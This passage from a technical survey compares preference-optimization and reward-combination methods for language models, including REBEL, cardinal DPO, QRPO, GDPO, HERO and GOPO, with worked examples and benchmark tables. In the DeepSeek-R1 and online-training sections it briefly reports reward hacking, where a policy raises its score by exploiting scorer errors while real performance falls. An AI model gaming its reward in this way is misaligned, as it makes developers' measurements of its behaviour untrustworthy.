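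IPO also uses a squared error, but it gives every pair the same target, which is 5 at this $\beta$. These targets conflict because if A leads B by 5 and B leads C by 5, then A leads C by 10 rather than 5. Training on all three pairs with IPO gives gaps of 3.3, 3.3 and 6.7. With score differences as targets, one policy can fit all the pairs exactly, because the difference between A and C is always the sum of the other two.

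Larger score gaps also produce larger updates at the start of training, when the update for A over C is eleven times that for A over B. The update shrinks as the policy nears the target and reverses if the policy overshoots, so a score that always ranks A above C no longer drives their probabilities apart without limit. As with a margin, however, the loss does not depend on the level of the scores, and both probabilities in a pair can still fall.

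Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use this loss as a simpler replacement for PPO. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Sample one response to each prompt from the current policy, and a second from either the current policy or a fixed dataset.
2. Score both responses.
3. Minimize the squared loss, with the current policy as the reference model.

The method needs no value model and no clipping. Because the reference model changes every round, the penalty keeps the policy near its previous version rather than the starting model. Matrenok and colleagues show that $N$ rounds at a given $\beta$ have the same best policy as one round at $\beta/N$, so ten rounds at $\beta=1$ move the policy as far from the starting model as one round at $\beta=0.1$.

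REBEL outperformed both PPO and DPO at summarizing Reddit posts with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The comparison with PPO is more informative because both methods score responses generated during training. DPO trained on a fixed dataset, so REBEL's advantage over it could come from the newly generated responses instead of the score gaps. When Matrenok and colleagues ran REBEL offline on coding problems, it did worse than DPO.

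### Asking people for the size of the difference

Whitfill and Slocum apply the same loss to preference strengths reported by people. After proving that comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model, they asked labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Money is useful here because a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements, whereas a rating of 5 on a five-point scale is not worth five ratings of 1. The amount each labeler gives replaces the score difference in the loss, a method they call cardinal DPO.

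Five labelers priced more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming a price took 6 to 10 percent longer than only picking a winner. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error, and the price of the better answer was 6.34. In another, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the price of the more formal one was 0.13. The prices are noisy, since the labelers' agreement on a small shared sample was only about 67 percent.

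To check the prices against people's overall preferences, Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could say which model was better as a whole. Each method then chose a mixture of the two models. Cardinal DPO put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16, with both counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. The prices therefore contain information that the labels lack. But each method had only one number to fit, and Whitfill and Slocum expanded this version of the test after it looked promising in a pilot, which may have inflated the difference.

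They also trained a Mistral-7B model on the priced pairs. The first five rows of the table give the percentage of held-out pairs on which each model favored the response labelers preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
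| Weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Cardinal DPO did better on expensive pairs and worse on style, which is the trade-off the prices are meant to produce. The evidence that the resulting model is better is weak, because both methods were barely above chance over all pairs and the Arena-Hard result compares two models that each won at most 6 percent of the time. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO was right on 65.0 percent of all pairs and DPO on 50.0 percent, while at $\beta = 0.25$ both were right on 34.0 percent.

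The difference was much larger in a simulation. Whitfill and Slocum used a reward model in place of people, trained cardinal DPO on its score gaps and DPO only on which response won, and measured the reward of the trained models' responses. Cardinal DPO's improvement over the starting model was about 50 percent larger than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000.

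### Squared error or soft labels

A larger study at NVIDIA found the opposite. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, treat the squared loss as one member of a family. Every member compares $u=\beta[h_\pi(x,y_1)-h_\pi(x,y_2)]$ with $g=\eta[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)]$, where $\eta$ sets the scale of the scores. The members differ in how they measure the distance between the two. One option is the squared error. Another turns the score gap into a soft label, $p=\sigma(g)$, and minimizes

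$$-\big[p\log\sigma(u)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-u)\big].$$

Both losses are lowest when $u=g$. If the score gap is infinite, $p$ is 1 and the soft-label loss becomes DPO. If the gap is the same constant for every pair, the squared loss becomes IPO.

The two losses have the same target but reach it differently. The table shows each loss's push on two pairs at the start of training, with $\beta=1$ and $\eta=10$, so the target gaps are still 0.5 and 5.5.

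| Pair | DPO | Soft label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.5 |

With soft labels, the push never exceeds 1, however large the gap, but with a squared error it has no limit. A few pairs with very large gaps can then dominate an update, even if those gaps are scoring mistakes.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared the losses by training Llama 3 models on chat prompts. A large reward model supplied all the scores and judged the results, so the experiment measured how well each method optimizes a known score. The offline methods paired the best of several responses with a random one. The comparison also included KTO, which learns from single responses labeled good or bad. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the trained model beat its starting point.

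| Method | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Soft label | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Squared error | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Soft label, online | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared error, online | 77.9 | 78.5 |

Offline, soft labels did no better than DPO, and the squared error did clearly worse. Sampling fresh responses helped with both losses, but the choice of loss also mattered. On the 70B model, offline DPO outperformed even the squared error with fresh responses. The online runs used four responses per prompt instead of two, but four responses made no clear difference offline.

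The NVIDIA result conflicts with the simulation by Whitfill and Slocum, although both used a reward model as the source of truth. The NVIDIA result deserves more weight because Sun, Zhang and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately, and because REBEL also performed worse than DPO in the well-tuned coding experiment of Matrenok and colleagues. A developer who wants to use score gaps in an offline loss should probably start with soft labels. The gaps may also matter less when there are many pairs, since margins based on them helped most when pairs were scarce. The NVIDIA experiment used about 120,000 prompts.

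### Why single responses are harder

An external score belongs to one response, so training on differences discards part of it. The formula for the best policy gives a target for each response separately:

$$h_{\pi^*}(x,y)=\frac{R(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)}{\beta}.$$

Responses that score above the threshold $\beta\log Z(x)$ become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If the reference model produces only the four biographies, with equal probability, the threshold at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.859. The target log-ratios are then 0.91 for A, 0.41 for B, −4.59 for C and −5.09 for D. Both accurate biographies gain probability and both inaccurate ones lose it, a distinction that can't be made with a loss based on differences.

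The threshold has to be right for each prompt. Suppose the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $\beta=0.1$. On an easy prompt, where the reference model is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold is 0.99, and the best policy makes each correct answer 1.1 times as likely as under the reference model. On a hard prompt, where the reference model is right once in a thousand attempts, the threshold is 0.31, and the best policy makes each correct answer about 960 times as likely.

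A developer could estimate $Z(x)$ by sampling from the reference model and averaging $\exp(R/\beta)$. This works for the biographies, where ten samples give the threshold to within about 0.03. On the hard prompt, ten samples will almost certainly all be wrong, so the estimated threshold will be 0. The average depends mostly on rare, high-scoring responses that a small sample misses. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate at $\beta=0.1$ takes more than $10^{40}$ samples per prompt.

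### Assuming or learning the threshold

KTO avoids the calculation by using one reference point for a whole batch of prompts, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Training pushes the log-ratios of good responses above this point and those of bad responses below it, with a curve based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, point out that using one reference point amounts to assuming a constant partition function. KTO would therefore treat correct answers to the easy and hard prompts alike. It also needs a pass mark to turn a graded score into a good or bad label, which makes A and B equal.

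KTO's advantage is that its data are easy to collect, since one user clicking thumbs up or thumbs down is enough. It also works when good and bad responses are imbalanced. Guo and colleagues discarded 99 percent of the bad responses in a dataset, and the model they trained with KTO still won 48.3 percent of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses. With all the data and $\beta=0.1$, however, average response length rose from 114 to 236 during training and the win rate fell by 6.6 points.

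Richemond and colleagues instead train a second network, $V(x)$, to predict the threshold. Their method, direct reward optimization (DRO), minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-V(x)-\beta h_\pi(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

In DRO, the policy and $V$ can be optimized independently and still provably reach the best policy and the true threshold, provided that the data cover every response the reference model can produce. PPO also subtracts a learned value from the reward, but only to reduce noise. DRO trains on a fixed dataset of responses, so a wrong value changes which policy the training favors.

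Real datasets cover far from every response, and the method is weak when they contain only one per prompt. The network $V$ can then predict that response's score exactly, which brings the loss to zero while the policy stays equal to the reference model. The policy learns only to the extent that $V$ can't memorize individual prompts and has to predict typical values for similar ones. Having several scored responses per prompt makes this failure less likely, because a single value of $V$ can't match several different scores. Richemond and colleagues report that DRO clearly outperformed KTO on UltraFeedback with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. DRO is also less simple than DPO because it trains two networks together.

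### Estimating the threshold from the data

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, estimate the threshold from the scored responses already in the dataset. One of the two losses they propose for a prompt with $K$ responses, InfoNCA, has the same form as the listwise loss that matches the policy's shares to a target distribution. It includes DPO as a special case and, like DPO, depends only on differences between log-ratios.

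The other loss, noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), also controls each log-ratio separately. It comes from a classification task, which is to tell whether a response came from the best policy or from the reference model. With a temperature $\tau$ for the scores, each response gets a weight $w_i=\exp(R_i/\tau)/\sum_j\exp(R_j/\tau)$, and the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\pi(x,y_i)\big)+\tfrac1K\log\sigma\big(-\beta h_\pi(x,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

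The first term raises the response's probability and the second lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta h_\pi(x,y_i)=\log(Kw_i)$. Here $Kw_i$ is $\exp(R_i/\tau)$ divided by its average over the $K$ responses, so that average takes the place of the partition function. With $\beta=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the targets for the four biographies are the same as those above.

This works only if the responses in the dataset are typical of the reference model. If the dataset contains only C and D, the targets are 0.22 and −0.28, so the policy becomes about 1.2 times as likely to write C, even though C is mostly wrong. NCA compares each response with the others in the dataset, not with everything the policy could write.

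Chen and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt with scores from GPT-4. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, DPO scored 7.34, InfoNCA 7.63 and NCA 7.52. People preferred NCA's answers to DPO's in 59.4 percent of comparisons. DPO can also use all four responses, by pairing the best with each of the others, and people preferred this version to ordinary DPO in 58.1 percent of comparisons. Most of the gain in human preference may therefore come from using more responses rather than from the scores.

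The case for controlling each log-ratio is stronger on reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained a larger model, Mixtral-8×7B, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions without numerical scores. DPO lowered its average over eight reasoning, coding and maths tests from 56.3 to 50.1 percent, while NCA raised it to 57.9. In their experiments, the probability of the preferred responses fell with DPO and rose with NCA. Since the pairs had no scores, the sizes of the scores can't explain the improvement, and preventing the fall in probability is a more likely cause.

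Guo and colleagues get a similar result by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. They prove that, when averaged over all possible pairs, it has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[s(y)\log\pi(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\tfrac12\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\beta h_\pi(y_1)-\beta h_\pi(y_2)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $s(y)$ is the response's average win rate minus one half, and the divergence compares two coin flips with the given chances of heads. The first part raises or lowers each response according to its own number. An external score minus its average can replace the win rate, which gives 0.30, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.30 for the biographies. The second part keeps the policy near the reference model and uses no labels, so it can include responses that nobody has scored.

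Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) treats all the unscored responses as one "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the scored responses, so computing it takes almost no work. Any single long response is extremely unlikely, so the hyper response has a probability of nearly 1 under both models and a log-ratio of nearly 0. This gives the scored responses a fixed point of comparison, so their probabilities can no longer all fall together without affecting the loss.

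On the scored UltraFeedback data, PRO scored within half a point of NCA on two benchmarks and did better on two others, by 0.7 points on GPQA and 3.7 on TruthfulQA. It can also learn from very uneven data, but only with a suitable weight on the second part of the loss. When Guo and colleagues kept only 1 percent of the good responses, the win rate was 5.6 percent at a weight of 2.5 and 57.2 percent at 17.5, which is higher than the 53.4 percent they got with the full dataset.

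### Choosing a score with a known threshold

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, changes the score so that nobody has to estimate the threshold. The partition function is the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses, so it depends only on how their scores are distributed. QRPO replaces each score with its quantile $q(x,y)$, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, 10 percent of the reference model's responses have a quantile below 0.1, 20 percent have one below 0.2, and so on. The quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, and the average becomes an integral:

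$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\Big[\beta e^{t/\beta}\Big]_0^1=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

The constant is the same for every prompt, and the loss for a single response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\Big(q(x,y)-\beta\log\big[\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big]-\beta h_\pi(x,y)\Big)^2\Big].$$

At $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203 and $\beta\log Z$ is 0.770, so only responses above the 77th percentile gain probability. The target for the best response is ten times its original probability, and the target for a median response is about one fifteenth of its original probability. In general, no response's target is more than about $1/\beta$ times its original probability, so $\beta$ has a similar meaning for every score. The result is roughly the policy a developer would get by sampling $1/\beta+1$ responses, here 11, and keeping the best.

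A smaller $\beta$ raises the threshold, to 0.95 at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.001$, so most of the responses in a dataset become less likely. At $\beta=0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues saw preferred responses gain probability and rejected ones lose it. At 0.01 and below, both lost probability, as often happens with DPO. Their best chat results still came from values as low as 0.0003, where the policy has to find better responses by generalizing from what it learns to avoid. These runs improved quickly and later got sharply worse. For training on many tasks, Matrenok and colleagues recommend several rounds at a larger $\beta$, with fresh responses in each round.

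### When the score has few values

The constant is wrong if many responses tie. Suppose a score has four equally likely values, such as the number of tests passed out of three. The quantiles are then 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, and the exact partition function is

$$Z=\tfrac14\big(e^{2.5}+e^{5}+e^{7.5}+e^{10}\big)\approx 5{,}999,$$

so the threshold is 0.870, not 0.770. With the constant for continuous scores, the targets would add up to a total probability of 2.7, which no policy can reach.

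The error can reverse the direction of an update. On a hard coding problem where 80 percent of the reference model's programs pass no tests, a program that passes none has a quantile of 0.80. This is above the continuous formula's threshold of 0.770, so that formula would make the failing program more likely. If the other 20 percent pass every test, the exact threshold is 0.882, and the failing program correctly becomes less likely.

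Matrenok and colleagues give a formula for such cases. The developer samples from the reference model, estimates the probability $\hat P_i$ of each score value $r_i$ for that prompt, and calculates

$$Z(x)\approx\sum_i\hat P_i\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\sum_{r_j\le r_i}\hat P_j\Big).$$

They recommend it when a score has fewer than about ten possible values. This again requires estimating a threshold for each prompt, and they did not study how noisy that estimate is. QRPO therefore adds little for a pass/fail check, especially since online DPO already works well with such checks.

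### What quantiles discard

A quantile gives a response's rank among the reference model's responses but not the size of the gaps between scores. The table compares the best policies for the four biographies at $\beta=0.1$, with equal reference probabilities and the exact partition function in both cases.

| Response | Score | Probability with the score | Quantile | Probability with the quantile |
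|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.620 | 1.00 | 0.918 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.376 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

With quantiles, the policy strongly prefers A to B because of a difference of one claim in twenty, which the fact-checker may have misjudged. The gap between B and C, which separates the accurate biographies from the inaccurate ones, counts no more than the gap between A and B.

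A developer can apply a function to the quantile, for example to make the scores follow a normal distribution, and calculate the new constant with a similar integral. This changes the distribution of the scores but doesn't restore the gaps between the original scores, because the function receives only the rank. Quantiles also remove differences between prompts. The best of several bad answers to a hard prompt gets a quantile of 1, just like the best of several excellent answers to an easy one. QRPO keeps more information than a single comparison, but it doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, which may be needed to choose between two models.

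### How well QRPO works

The quantiles are estimates. With ten reference responses, the estimate of a true quantile of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.09, nearly enough to move a response across the threshold at $\beta=0.1$. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Using more helped when the training responses came from the reference model, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model, because most of the stronger model's responses scored near the top.

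They trained 225 models with each method and used a validation set to pick the best. On LeetCode, QRPO scored 32.7 percent and DPO scored 30.2 percent. QRPO's lead is plausible but not large compared with the standard deviations over three runs, which were 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO. Ordinary supervised training on correct programs reached 18.8 percent, less than the starting model's 20.9.

The chat experiments used scores from a reward model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

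| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO had the highest win rate in both Llama rows. On Mistral, it barely beat SimPO on one dataset and tied with DPO and SimPO on the other. Without the length correction, its Mistral win rates were below DPO's on both datasets. On Llama with UltraFeedback, QRPO beat DPO by a large margin, but SimPO, which trains only on pairs, achieved most of the same gain, so much of QRPO's advantage there may have little to do with using scores.

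In the Magpie-Air experiments, QRPO used a single reference response per prompt, so every estimated quantile was either 0 or 1. Each training example recorded only whether the response scored at least as high as one response from the reference model, which is no more detailed than a pairwise label. The policy can still learn about rank from these labels when they are averaged over many similar prompts, but the finer information in each score can't directly explain the Magpie-Air results.

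### Length bias after conversion to pairs

In chat experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, DPO favored long answers when trained on data converted to pairs, while QRPO and REBEL did not. SimPO, which also trains on pairs, favored long answers as strongly as DPO did, even though its answers were shorter on average.

Converting scores to preference labels can create this bias even when the scores do not favor length, if long answers often win by a little and sometimes lose by a lot. Suppose the longer answer wins seven pairs by 0.01 each and loses three by 0.03 each. The average score gap slightly favors the shorter answer, but 70 percent of the labels favor the longer one. Matrenok and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the result for REBEL, which trains on score gaps between paired responses and also showed no bias. That result also shows that a method can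 avoid the bias without training on single responses.

However, QRPO can still produce long answers. On Llama with UltraFeedback, correcting for length cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 65.6 to 49.8 percent but raised DPO's from 34.3 to 39.4 percent, which suggests that the QRPO model wrote much longer answers there. Developers should therefore measure length on new prompts even after training directly on a score that does not reward length.

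## Reinforcement learning on both signals

Regression methods need the external score in a particular form, such as a gap between two responses or a quantile. Online reinforcement learning has no such requirement because it uses the score only as a multiplier in the update. The score can come from a fact-checker, a reward model or a formula that combines them. The update takes one number per response, so a developer with both signals has to decide how to combine them. That choice can determine, for example, whether training makes a mostly wrong biography more or less likely.

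### What online training costs

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that training on automatic checks removes both the reward-model stage and DPO's pairwise loss. However, the policy has to write new responses throughout training, and these have to be scored. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training steps in which the policy wrote 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens to each of 32 questions. If the 1,700 steps of the final stage used the same batch size, that stage needed about 870,000 scored responses. Training R1 took about 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000 at $2 an hour, not counting 101,000 GPU-hours for an earlier model, R1-Zero. At the rubric-grading prices given earlier for HealthBench, scoring 870,000 responses would cost about $116,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $390 with Gemma 4 26B.

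Online training also gives the policy more chances to exploit a scorer's errors than training on a fixed dataset does, and with two scorers the policy can exploit the errors of either.

### How developers came to mix the signals

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI combined rules with a reward model in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They explain that human labels can make a model overcautious or judgmental if annotators lack precise instructions, and that a change in safety policy may require new labels. Their method uses a language model to grade each response against short rules about desired and undesired behavior, then adds the result to the reward model's score. The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety against usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

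*Tulu 3* (2024) used the two signals in separate stages, first fine-tuning on preferences and then running PPO on maths problems and instructions with checkable constraints. In the PPO stage, a verification function replaced the reward model. This stage improved results on targeted benchmarks such as GSM8K, while results on other tasks held steady. The order may matter, since Lanchantin and colleagues kept the maths gains only when they trained on chat first.

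DeepSeek-R1's final training stage mixed reasoning prompts with general ones. Rules supplied the reward for maths, coding and logic problems. General prompts used a format check and a reward model that scored either helpfulness or safety, depending on the prompt. All responses also received a reward for the share of words in the target language, because the model tended to mix languages while reasoning. The stage raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1 to 87.6 percent and accuracy on AIME 2024 from 78.1 to 79.8 percent.

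The developers added general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In a run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance fell on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

Technical reports from 2026 describe a wider mix of rewards. Weng and colleagues cite reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, among others, as evidence that rubrics, judge models and programmatic checks are useful in large-scale post-training. Plesner and colleagues cite reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi when discussing rewards for style, consistency and length as well as correctness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that combining checks on closed-form problems with rubrics on open questions worked better than using either alone.

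In DeepSeek-R1's final stage, the prompt determines whether a rule or a reward model scores the response, so no response gets conflicting scores from the two. The biographies have both scores, and these conflict for C, which fails the check even though raters like it best.

### Adding the two scores

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Suppose the check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the two weights add up to 1. The table shows the total reward for each biography.

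| Weight on the check | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With a weight of 0.2, C has the highest combined score even though it fails the check. GRPO then gives C an advantage of 1.00 and A an advantage of −0.38, so training reinforces a mostly wrong biography and suppresses the most accurate one. B overtakes C once the weight exceeds 0.23, and A overtakes C above 0.41. If preference scores always lie between 0 and 1, any weight above 0.5 guarantees that a failing response never outranks a passing one. Many reward models produce unbounded scores, which must be rescaled to this range for the guarantee to hold.

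Getting the order right may not be enough to make the sum useful. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems using a weighted sum of a rule-based check and a reward model's score. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check, the models averaged 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 percent on four benchmarks with easy-to-check answers. Training on the check alone gave 58.3 percent, so adding the reward model's score raised the average by only 0.4 points at best.

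Weng and colleagues had more success with a sum for open-ended tasks. Their reward combines a rubric score $s_r$, the share of programmatic checks passed $s_c$, and a judge's overall grade $s_g$, all between 0 and 1:

$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}.$$

They reduce $\alpha$ steadily during training, so the overall grade counts for less as the policy has more time to learn the grade's weaknesses. After about 800 steps, Qwen3-4B's average over five writing and instruction-following benchmarks rose from 51.4 to 60.1, and three other models gained between 4.7 and 8.0 points. These figures compare each model with its own starting point, so they show that a bounded sum can work but not that it works better than other ways of combining the same scores.

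### Normalizing each score separately

GRPO can lose information when it normalizes a sum of rewards. Suppose there are two pass/fail checks and two responses, one of which fails both. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one check or both, because dividing by the sample standard deviation removes the difference. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing each reward within the group before adding them. The better response then gets 0.71 for passing one check and 1.41 for passing both. A final normalization over the whole batch keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards.

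This method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), cannot resolve every conflict. If two pass/fail checks give opposite results on every response in a group, their normalized values cancel and the policy learns nothing from that group. Liu and colleagues use one such group of three responses as an example of GDPO preserving information, but adding the two values removes that information.

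For the biographies, the normalized check is 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Adding the normalized preference scores gives A 0.22, B 1.47, C 0.41 and D −2.09 before the batch step. B comes first, but C still ranks above A. A plain sum with equal weights puts A ahead of C, so GDPO does worse here. The preference scores vary less than the check results, and normalization gives both the same spread, so preference counts for more. If all the preference gaps were ten times smaller, GDPO would give the same advantages, even though the raters would be almost indifferent.

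GDPO did better than GRPO when Liu and colleagues trained models to use software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correct format, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO. Subtracting only the mean, which also preserves some of the distinctions that GRPO loses, gave 29.3 percent accuracy, and no responses had the correct format. Neither reward came from a model trained on preferences. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book based on experiments with one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed.

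### Rewarding preference only after a pass

When rewards are added together, their weights do not reliably set priorities if one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on maths with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The models quickly learned to write short responses, and accuracy fell at first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

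The solution was to give the length reward only to correct responses. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. Before this training, the model answered 55.4 percent correctly and exceeded the limit in 85.6 percent of responses.

| Method | Length reward | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | For every short response | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
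| GDPO | For every short response | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With either method, the condition raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points but also led to more long responses. It also made the effect of the weights more predictable, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of responses over the limit. Verma recommends the same approach, making other rewards depend on correctness, once the policy starts to exploit a combined reward.

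This rule gives biography A a total of 1.2, B 1.6, and C and D 0. C can no longer benefit from being popular. But if all the responses to a prompt fail, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing, just as with the check alone.

Hybrid ensemble reward optimization (HERO), the method of Tao and colleagues, keeps some information about failing responses. It divides the responses to a prompt into those that pass and those that fail, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set. Let $q$ run from 0 for the lowest score in a set to 1 for the highest. With a width $b$, the reward is

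$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1-b+2bq & \text{if the response passes,}\\ -b+2bq & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

With $b=0.05$, B gets 1.05, A 0.95, C 0.05 and D −0.05. The preference score can change the order of A and B, or of C and D, but it cannot move C above A. Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for problems with easy-to-check answers and 0.1 for the others.

They compared HERO with training on either signal alone. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy on easy-to-check benchmarks, then on hard-to-check ones. The model began at 48.2 / 47.1.

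| Training problems | Check alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, but on hard-to-check problems it beat the reward model alone by less than three points. Tao and colleagues chose these problems because the check rejected the model's answers, so many groups probably contained no passing response and the reward model supplied most of the signal.

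HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. This raised the average score on easy-to-check problems from 60.8 to 62.0. A developer has to apply such a weight after GRPO's normalization, since dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the failures. Adding preference scores only to failing responses raised accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 percent on the easy-to-check benchmarks and from 62.2 to 68.4 percent on a hard-to-check one. But ranking the failures also weakens the limit on the reward model's influence. If every response to a prompt fails, the rewards differ by at most $2b$, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which scales even tiny differences up to a standard deviation of one. The reward model alone therefore determines the update on the prompts that are hardest for the policy.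 Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep its influence small.

### Ranking instead of adding

HERO still uses the sizes of the reward model's scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that a preference-trained reward model is more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is. Its training data contain only comparisons, and the sizes of its scores can be noisy or poorly calibrated. Their method, group ordinal policy optimization (GOPO), therefore keeps only the order. With $\rho(i)$ for the rank of response $i$ in a group of $G$, where rank 1 is best, the advantage is

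$$A_i=2-\big(\rho(i)-1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

The best response always gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. With the preference score alone, C gets 2, B 0.67, A −0.67 and D −2.

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on summarization and chat, with GPT-5 as the judge. At matching training steps with Qwen3-8B, GOPO won 52 to 61 percent of comparisons on summarization and 46 to 59 percent on chat. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of this speedup may come from larger updates. With eight responses per prompt, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO. Choi and colleagues also report that GOPO moves away from the reference model faster.

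The argument for ranks is strongest when score sizes are mostly noise. But Kaufmann and colleagues found that the gaps a reward model learns correlate with true preference strength, so discarding them loses information. Ranks also enlarge trivial differences, as QRPO's quantiles do.

Group verifiability-prioritised preference policy optimisation (G3PO; Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, November 2026) extends this idea to two signals. It ranks the responses by the check first and uses the preference score only to order responses with the same result. It then applies GOPO's formula, and responses that tie on both signals share their average rank. The table compares the advantages computed by the methods so far, using GRPO's normalization for the sums, the gated reward and HERO.

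| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum, 0.2 on the check | −0.38 | 0.85 | 1.00 | −1.46 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.22 | 1.47 | 0.41 | −2.09 |
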